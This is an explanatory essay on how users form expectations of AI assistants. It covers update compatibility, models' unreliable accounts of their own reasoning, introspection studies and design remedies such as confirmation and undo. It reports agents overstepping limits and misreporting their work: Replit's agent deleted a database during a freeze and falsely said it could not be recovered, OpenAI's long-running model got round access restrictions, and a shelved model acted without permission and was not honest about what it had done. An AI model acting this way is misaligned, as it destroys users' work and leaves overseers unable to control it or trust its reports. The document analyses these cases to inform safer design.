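People have to use an assistant many times to learn where it goes wrong, and an update can immediately make that knowledge out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. They showed that an update can make such a system more accurate and still lower the combined performance of the person and the system, for example when the new version makes mistakes where the person has learned to trust the system.

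### Updates that move the errors

The assembly-line game with Marvin shows how an update can do this. Players gained 4 cents by accepting correct advice and lost 16 by accepting wrong advice. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are small circles, and Marvin is wrong about all of these and right about everything else. A player who has worked this out overrides Marvin on small circles and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 objects. The table compares two invented updates that each halve the number of errors.

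| Marvin's errors per 100 objects | Accuracy | Earnings if the player keeps the old rule | Earnings once the player knows the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: all 20 small circles | 80% | 320 cents | 320 cents |
| After one update: the 10 small red circles | 90% | 320 cents | 360 cents |
| After a different update: 10 large squares | 90% | 120 cents | 360 cents |

In the last row, the player still overrides Marvin on small circles, where its advice is now good, and accepts its advice on large squares, where the advice is now bad. She earns 200 cents less on the first hundred objects than she did before the update. Even if she learns the new errors at once after that, she gains only 40 cents per hundred over her old earnings, so she has to judge another 500 objects to make up the loss.

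Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible when it fits what users have already learned. The simplest measure of this is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The update that leaves errors only on small red circles scores 80/80, or 100 per cent, and the one that moves the errors to large squares scores 70/80, or 87.5 per cent. That is the lowest possible score here, because a version that makes only ten errors can get at most ten of the 80 previously right answers wrong. A score that looks fairly high can therefore accompany a large loss.

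Like average accuracy, the measure counts every case equally, so an assistant could keep 99 per cent of its correct answers but lose the ones about drug doses. Language models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so an unchanged assistant that gets each question right nine times in ten would be only 90 per cent compatible with itself.

On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates, as one would expect, because these methods normally take no account of what the previous version got right. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors, with the developer choosing its weight. A heavier penalty keeps the new version closer to what users know but tends to make it somewhat less accurate. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) improved this trade-off by fitting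 the training to particular users, by about 20 per cent on average and up to 300 per cent for certain users. This probably helps because each person has experience of only part of the system's error boundary, and a new error outside that part contradicts nothing they have learned.

In Norman's scheme, an update changes the target system while much of the system image stays the same. Even a supplier that announces the change can't list new errors it hasn't found.

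An update can also make users wrong about how an assistant behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction in their working environment, but this one often kept trying.

Someone who had used the earlier models could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's models respect restrictions. That belief would have predicted their behaviour well, but OpenAI says that in at least one task they gave up for lack of persistence, and this looked the same as obeying. The theorem about causal models gives a reason to expect trouble here, because a user who doesn't know why a system stops can't tell which changes will make it carry on. The users in this case were OpenAI's staff, and the company does not report what they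 had expected. So although the change surprised developers, the case only suggests how it might surprise customers.

### An assistant's account of itself

Users can ask an assistant how it works, and many will believe the answer. If the answer is false, the fault is in the system image, and users get a wrong model directly from it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model misdescribing how it works. Researchers traced some of the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, for instance, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned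 to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

A user who accepts the explanation is wrong about how the assistant adds, but can still predict its answer to this sum and probably to most sums of the same size. The explanation could mislead them about longer numbers. Anyone who can carry the 1 can add two twenty-digit numbers by repeating the same step, but a method that combines an estimate with a last digit may not work for numbers that long.

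Anthropic found a more worrying mismatch when it gave Claude a harder problem, the cosine of a large number. Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead there. But when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the activity inside the model. Someone who read only the text could have found the steps convincing in every case.

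Even on short prompts, Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may come from the researchers' tools. The model could have performed a calculation that the method did not detect.

If an assistant says it has no information about one person, users may infer that it does have information about the people it describes. Anthropic found that Claude declined to answer by default, and that a pattern of activity associated with familiar names switched this default off. Claude declined a question about "Michael Batkin", a name it did not recognise. But when Claude recognises a name and has no other information about the person, the same pattern can suppress the refusal, and Claude may then invent an answer. Its honest refusals about complete strangers are therefore a poor guide to how it will answer questions about people when it recognises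 only their names.

### How far models can report their own states

Researchers have since tested whether models' reports about themselves ever draw on what is happening inside them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results "mixed". In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it had information about itself that its behaviour alone did not reveal. In another, models judged matters such as whether a sentence was grammatical. If a model were consulting its own internal probabilities, its judgements should match those probabilities better than they match another model's, but they did not.

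A report can also be true without any inspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, simply because its developers trained it to. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

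- It describes the internal state correctly.
- It depends on that state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- The dependence runs inside the model, which cannot simply infer its state from odd text it has already produced.
- The report comes from some internal representation of the state, and is not just the state turned directly into words.

The researchers altered activity inside a model while leaving the visible text unchanged, and found evidence that the alterations caused the model's reports.

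Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They re-examined a test in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. In another test, models asked to detect tampering with their internal states could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual.

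Both sets of findings could be correct. Smoke sets off a smoke alarm, but steam from a shower can too, so someone who only hears the alarm does not know which one caused it.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) discusses a worry that matters to users: a system's report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. For example, developers might train an assistant to say that it cannot search the web. This is true until the supplier adds a search tool, but the assistant may keep saying so afterwards. A user can safely treat such a statement like a sentence in an old manual, as information about the product when somebody last checked.

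People also give false accounts of themselves. The survey mentions experiments, published by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them. But a colleague who is wrong about why she chose a supplier can usually be trusted to know whether she has sent the order, whereas a user may have to doubt both an assistant's explanation of its choices and its report of what it has done.

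### The deletion that could be undone

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language. At first he liked Replit so much that he called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood. Then, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

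The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his posts saying that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. By July 19, he had found that the rollback function worked after all.

The Stack quotes a passage from Replit's introductory guide that correctly describes a rollback as reversing database changes as well as edits to the program. The guide and the agent, both part of the system image, therefore contradicted each other, and Lemkin at first believed the agent. The Stack fairly suggests that he should have read the manual, but an assistant that will answer any question about the product gives people a reason not to, especially when its answer seems to fit their exact situation. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

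His user model had failed in two ways that Degani and Heymann's test would distinguish. He had expected the freeze to prevent changes, but the agent could still make them, which is a blocking state. Afterwards he believed that recoverable data was lost, which is an error state. Wrongly believing that data is lost is the safer kind of mistake, though it could still lead somebody to spend weeks rebuilding it. An agent that wrongly said a deletion could be undone might do more harm, because the user would have less reason to keep a backup.

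Whether a rollback works depends on the service around the language model, so the agent needed the guide, or a test of the function, to answer correctly. Better introspection would not have corrected its claim. The agent also attributed the deletion to "panic". It may have said this only because a person would be likely to say it after doing such damage, and a user who took it literally might waste effort trying to keep the agent calm.

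Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's own posts, and he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack notes. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for what looked like a quickly made test project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the agent had deleted the data, called this unacceptable, and confirmed that users could restore a whole project with one click.

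### Hours of work that nobody watches

Lemkin soon discovered that his database was gone, but an agent that works alone for hours can take many more actions before anybody checks. A user whose expectations come from short chats may not realise how much difference this makes.

Suppose an agent goes beyond its instructions in one action out of every 1,000, and each short task takes five actions. After 100 short tasks, the user has about a 61 per cent chance of having seen no violation (0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.61). If they then give the agent a job that takes 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one violation is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup> ≈ 0.86). The agent is no less reliable per action than before, but a user who believes it does what it is told will probably be wrong on the first long job.

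This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, which may be too generous. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though further training improved this. A user who states a rule at the start and sees the assistant follow it for ten minutes therefore has limited evidence that it will still follow the rule in the fifth hour.

Long jobs also make it harder to supervise an agent by approving one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. For example, a user might allow an agent to read a folder of contracts, write a summary and send an e-mail, without meaning to let it send the summary to a competitor.

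In one of OpenAI's cases, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results openly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got round restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI soon noticed the error and closed the public entry, but this did not reverse it, because several other participants had already seen the method and used it.

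Two parts of Norman's scheme fail in such cases. The user is not looking at the system image while the agent works, and may later have hours of records, too many to read. The design model is also inadequate, because the developers do not know what the system will do. OpenAI had not foreseen these failures and its existing tests missed them, so a better manual could not have warned users. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

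OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole run, and then restored limited internal access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour.

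The July case is good evidence that developers failed to predict a system, but not that users relied on it too much, since OpenAI does not describe how closely users watched it or what they expected it to do. The Replit case shows what one user believed, but gives little indication of how common such beliefs are or what Replit's developers had expected.

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company abandoned the model, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had designed it to handle more complex tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within what users had authorised, or for "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.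 According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model would go ahead without asking permission and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

Mint also reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks, but worse than its immediate predecessor in these two respects. OpenAI never released the model to the public. If it had, this would have been the kind of incompatible update that Bansal and colleagues describe. Customers who had learned that the previous version usually stayed within its instructions might have left the new one alone for longer, because it was better at the work. Many would then have relied on its final report to learn what it had done, and that report would have been less trustworthy than the previous version's.

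Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Users want an agent that persists, but they also need to know when it will stop and ask. If developers strike this balance differently in each version, users will have to relearn how long they can safely leave the agent alone.

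## Whether to teach users the mechanism or design around their errors

A developer who wants people to rely on an assistant more safely can try to teach them a more accurate model of it, or can leave their beliefs alone and change what the assistant shows them or lets them do. Some of the clearest experiments on teaching date from the early 1980s and used machines with only a few controls, but they show fairly precisely what kind of knowledge helps.

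### What it helps to know

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, asked 40 people to learn ten procedures for a small control panel with switches, buttons and indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Two procedures were for normal use and eight were for malfunctions, only some of which the operator could work around. Half the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram of the system behind the panel. In the diagram, power flowed from a ship's supply through an energy booster into two accumulators, and from whichever accumulator the operator selected to a phaser bank, a ray weapon from Star Trek.

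Participants who had studied the diagram spent 28 per cent less time learning the procedures than the rote group. A week later they got 79 per cent of the test trials right, compared with 71 per cent. Some procedures contained pointless steps. After a week, the diagram group skipped these in 48 per cent of the cases where they could, and the rote group in 16 per cent.

But the diagram took people about 19 minutes to learn and saved them less than 13 minutes of training, so it would not have been worthwhile for someone who only needed to learn the ten procedures once. Participants who knew about the components were also more likely to make the mistake of deciding that the machine was broken without pressing the firing button to check. Based on the percentages that Kieras and Bovair give, they did this about 49 times in 928 trials, compared with 15 times in 994 for the rote group.

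The diagram was also fictional. The panel had no booster or accumulators, only a laboratory computer that read the switches and controlled the lights. The participants had learned an "as if" model, which helped them because its parts were connected in the same way as the rules in the computer's program. In a second experiment, one man tried to fire the phasers with the power off to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, a test that would have been useful only with real accumulators.

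In that experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five with the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which needs at least seven. Four of the five without it started with a procedure that needs only five actions, but took an average of 26 to find it. Some of them said that the machine was random or that the experimenters were tricking them. With experience, they became as efficient by their third round of malfunctions as the diagram group had been in its second.

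Kieras then gave 30 people different versions of the lesson to find out which part had helped (*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, 1984). Those who learned which control governed which path of power needed an average of 6.3 actions to deal with each situation, and the others needed 21. Removing the Star Trek story and giving the parts dull names such as "pulser" made no difference. One group learned about antimatter, dilithium crystals and the storage of energy in rings, but nothing about the controls. They took 17.7 actions, against 24.3 for people who had learned nothing. Each of these two groups had only five people, so this difference could easily have been chance.

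Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps when the user needs to infer what to do and the knowledge makes that possible. People can telephone abroad without knowing how the network routes their calls, because the procedure is short and obvious. Knowing the mechanism is useful when the device or the goal is new, when there is a fault, or when the user has forgotten the procedure.

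Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran found much the same in 1983, using a calculator on which people enter both numbers before pressing the plus key. They taught one group step-by-step methods for typical problems. The other group also learned about the stack, the list where the calculator keeps numbers until it uses them. Knowing about the stack made little difference on routine problems but helped considerably when people had to invent a method for a new kind of problem.

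In *Tell me more?* (2012), Kulesza and colleagues found similar evidence with a system that learns. They taught people how a music recommender chose songs, and the participants whose models of it improved most were significantly more likely to get it working to their satisfaction. This may be because keen participants both learned more and put more effort into adjusting the recommender. Satisfaction is a fair test of a music recommender but a poor test of an assistant, because a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer about a drug.

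In all these experiments, people used their knowledge to decide how to operate a machine. Someone who relies on an AI assistant also has to judge its output, and knowledge that helps them operate it may not help with that.

### The writers who understood more and corrected less

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with a writing assistant. They gave 48 people who knew little about such tools up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When a participant pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text. Participants could also type instructions in a separate box, such as to use positive language. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

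Beforehand, 24 participants watched a four-minute functional video on how to use the program. The other 24 watched a structural video of nearly nine minutes, which covered the same material and also explained how the program worked. A large language model produced suggestions, and the program filtered them before showing any. The video also gave examples of how the text already in the letter and the instructions in the box changed the model's suggestions.

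The researchers expected the structural group to supervise the program better and write better letters. The group did understand the program better, but Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, found more mistakes per word in the group's finished letters. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which is usually considered moderate. To find out why, the researchers looked at which suggestions people had accepted.

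| | Functional video | Structural video |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the program filters its suggestions | 21% | 79% |
| Knew that the same model handles the letter and the instructions | 25% | 67% |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Share of the letter that participants typed themselves | 61% | 58% |
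| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 |

The groups did not differ clearly in how often they asked for suggestions, how many they accepted, how much they edited them or how many instructions they gave. Two of the researchers scored the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no clear difference either. Participants in both groups felt in control of their writing. In interviews, they attributed this to what the program let them do, such as asking for a suggestion only when they wanted one, rather than to knowing how it worked.

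Rismani and colleagues suggest that the structural group may have trusted the program too much because an explanation of how it worked made it seem competent. They offer this only as a possible interpretation, and there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

The researchers had predicted fewer mistakes in the structural group, but they report a one-sided test for more mistakes. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.025, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The analysis of accepted suggestions is weaker because it was exploratory and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Only the number of faulty suggestions per word passed the threshold (*p* = 0.015), while the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty did not (*p* = 0.084).

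The functional group also had more native English speakers (16) than the structural group (10). When the researchers adjusted for this, neither difference in accepted suggestions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.073 and 0.132). They report no such adjustment for the finished letters, where it matters more because Grammarly also counted mistakes that people had typed themselves.

The main experiment reversed the result of an earlier pilot study with eight people. In the pilot, 22 per cent of the suggestions that the functional group accepted were faulty, against 11 per cent in the structural group. The researchers used this difference to decide how many people the main experiment needed. Eight people are far too few to support a conclusion, but the reversal suggests that the results vary a great deal from one small sample to another.

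The experiment is therefore weak evidence that learning the mechanism makes people careless. It is stronger evidence that this lesson did not make them much more careful, because a large benefit would probably not have been measured as a loss.

### Whether the lesson had anything to do with the mistakes

Kieras and Bovair's standard gave little reason to expect the structural video to help. The planted mistakes came from a second request to the language model, to rewrite two of the suggestions with one mistake near the beginning of each. The video could not mention this request without revealing that the mistakes were planted, so the structural group's model of the program left out the part that mattered for the task.

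The parts that the video did explain may have slightly misled viewers. Language models learn from huge amounts of mostly grammatical text, so they rarely make spelling or agreement mistakes unless asked to. A viewer who correctly concluded this from the lesson had less reason to look for such mistakes. The filter may have misled people too. It removed duplicates and blocked content but didn't check grammar. Someone who hears that a program filters its suggestions could easily assume that it has removed the bad ones.

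Neither belief can have been very strong, because every participant noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes. When asked whether the suggestions were error-free, the structural group gave an average rating of 2.13 out of 5 and the functional group gave 1.71. Both groups also chose faulty suggestions less often than the roughly 40 per cent expected by chance. But they still had to find each mistake while writing under time pressure. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the structural group may have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its spelling.

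Teaching the right part of the mechanism might have worked. If the video had explained that the program spoils two suggestions in five, usually in the first few words, participants would have known where to look for errors. *From Use to Oversight* cites research on adaptive cruise control in which drivers who understood the system's operating logic, which includes when it will not brake, were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to work the controls.

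Most explanations of language models don't help users decide what to do. A user who knows that an assistant predicts the next word, for instance, still can't tell which of its answers are false. This may be why the video about next-word prediction in Chen and colleagues' experiments made no clear difference to how often people relied on wrong answers. Some facts about the mechanism do help. A user who knows that a correction disappears when the conversation ends will repeat it in the next one, and a user who knows that web search is off will look up recent news elsewhere.

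Developers can also teach people where a system fails without explaining why, as DeGuzman did with drivers. This is usually quicker than teaching the mechanism, but people tend to forget warnings about failures they never encounter, and an update can make the warnings false. Teaching the mechanism also takes a lot of time when an assistant has many users. If a million people watched a nine-minute video, they would spend 150,000 hours in total, and some would have to watch another after the next major update.

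### The feeling of understanding

An explanation can also make people overestimate how much they know. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked. People rated their understanding lower afterwards, because trying to explain the devices had shown them gaps in their knowledge. The effect was smaller or absent for other kinds of knowledge, such as the names of capital cities or how to carry out a familiar procedure.

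Rozenblit and Keil thought that people partly mistake what they can see of a device for knowledge in their heads. Someone who has watched a zip close many times feels that they understand it, and can usually look at one if they need to. People also rarely have to explain how a zip works, so they have few chances to find out that they can't.

The structural video may have produced a similar feeling. It named the parts of the program and showed examples of inputs and outputs, which is enough to make a mechanism seem familiar. One participant who had watched it said, "I am able to either use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them". The structural group also rated the program easier to use, but the difference did not meet the stricter threshold that Rismani and colleagues set because they compared five such ratings.

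But the experiment did not measure how well people thought they understood the program, so it cannot show that the illusion caused their mistakes. The functional group may have had the same illusion, since people overrate their understanding of zips even without watching a video about them. To test the idea, researchers could ask half of the people who watch the structural video to write down, before they start work, how the program produces a suggestion and where it might go wrong. If overconfidence is the problem, these people should accept fewer faulty suggestions than the other half.

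Testing people's understanding may be good practice in any case. Kieras and Bovair made participants retake a quiz on the diagram until they answered every question correctly. Few companies would ask that of customers, but a hospital or an airline could ask it of its staff.

### Changing what the system shows

A simpler remedy for the planted mistakes is a spelling and grammar checker. The researchers used one to count the errors in the finished letters. It could also have underlined errors while people were writing, and it would have worked equally well for someone who believed the suggestions came from a database. It would have missed some errors and marked some correct phrases as wrong, and writers might have relied on it instead of proofreading. Still, it would have shown people where many of the mistakes were, which neither video did.

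No such checker exists for most of what assistants write, so designers have to give users other signs of when to doubt an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* is one of the more careful studies of which signs work. Sunnie Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. They treated contradictions within an explanation as a warning, and they looked for sources to check the details.

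The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with access to responses prepared in advance. Each response was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations, so the researchers could compare each person's behaviour with and without each feature.

| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
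|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Links to sources | Rose, but by less than with an explanation | Fell |

Explanations therefore made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was right. When the explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with a consistent explanation or none. Sources were the only feature that both increased reliance on right answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones. The explanations in this experiment gave supporting detail for the answer, as assistants usually do, rather than an account of how the model had reached it.

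Sources also have drawbacks. They take time for the assistant to find and for the user to read. Participants who saw sources, an explanation or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is a problem when the answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also cites an earlier study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on the links. Someone who treats the presence of a link as proof, as Portia did, may be worse off than if there were no link.

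Showing people inconsistencies would require software that can find them. It could look for contradictions within an answer, or put the same question to the model several times and report any disagreement. Asking five times takes roughly five times as much computing, and the model may give the same wrong answer every time. Contradictions are also useful only if they occur more often in wrong answers than in right ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, contradictions were no more common in wrong answers, and people who heeded them were no more accurate.

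Even a good warning becomes less useful as errors become rarer. Suppose the software marks 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, and the user checks every answer it marks. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, out of 1,000 answers it marks 30 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so the user makes about four checks per mistake caught. If only 0.5 per cent are wrong, it marks three wrong answers and about 100 right ones, so the user makes about 34 checks per mistake caught. Most people would probably start ignoring the marks well before errors became that rare. They might also trust unmarked answers more than before, though four in ten mistakes would still be among them.

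An assistant can also say that it is unsure, but Steyvers and colleagues found that this does not help people find a better answer. When the answer is right, the warning leads the user to check it needlessly or reject it. Warnings also depend on the assistant being unsure when its answer is likely to be wrong, and the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were all overconfident.

To tell whether such a measure works, researchers have to count the right answers users reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its users accept 90 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so they end up with 72 + 8 = 80 correct answers. A warning then makes them 20 percentage points less likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. This cuts overreliance by a third, from 12 accepted wrong answers to eight,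 but users also reject 24 right answers instead of eight, so they end up with only 56 + 12 = 68 correct answers.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three measures meant to improve how people use a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing the model's advice. The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling when to follow the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

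### Changing what the system allows

All the measures so far depend on users noticing a sign and responding sensibly to it. A developer can also make users' mistakes less harmful, whatever users believe or notice.

A confirmation button enforced by ordinary code makes the user's belief that "it always asks first" true. It protects people better than a warning that the assistant may not ask, because it also works for people who never read the warning. In the terms of Degani and Heymann's test, it removes the error state by changing the machine rather than the user's model.

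Requests for confirmation interrupt the agent's work. A person who leaves an agent to work overnight may find that it stopped at eleven o'clock to ask a question. People who get many requests also learn to approve them without reading, so confirmation then gives little protection. A developer can reduce both problems by having the agent ask only before actions that the user can't reverse, such as paying a bill, sending a message or deleting the last copy of a file. But somebody has to decide which actions those are, and OpenAI found that approving actions one at a time can still let a harmful sequence through.

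The request also has to describe the action correctly. If the language model writes the description, the user may approve something different from what the agent does. A safer design has ordinary code read the pending command and display it, for example as "delete 1,206 records". This display is less friendly than a sentence from the assistant, and people without technical knowledge may find it hard to judge.

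Undo lets users reverse a mistake after it happens, without interrupting them beforehand or requiring a correct prediction. It also makes it more likely that the remaining errors will do little harm, which is one premise of the argument from past success. A person with an entirely false theory of a calendar assistant can rely on it fairly safely if they have 30 days to restore anything it deletes.

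They still have to notice the deletion within those 30 days and know that undo exists. Replit's rollback worked, but Jason Lemkin at first believed the agent's message that it wouldn't. An undo button that ordinary code placed beside the record of the deletion would have been harder to misunderstand. Undo also works only on what the system controls. It can restore a file, but it cannot make a competitor forget a summary that the agent has e-mailed to them.

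Keeping old versions takes storage, and the company still holds material the user may have deleted for good reason, such as a client's medical records. Restoring a version can also destroy later work. If an agent damages a shop's database on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, restoring Monday's copy will bring back the lost records but wipe out four days of orders. To keep those orders, the shop would need a way to reverse the agent's changes one by one, which is much harder to build than a single restore button.
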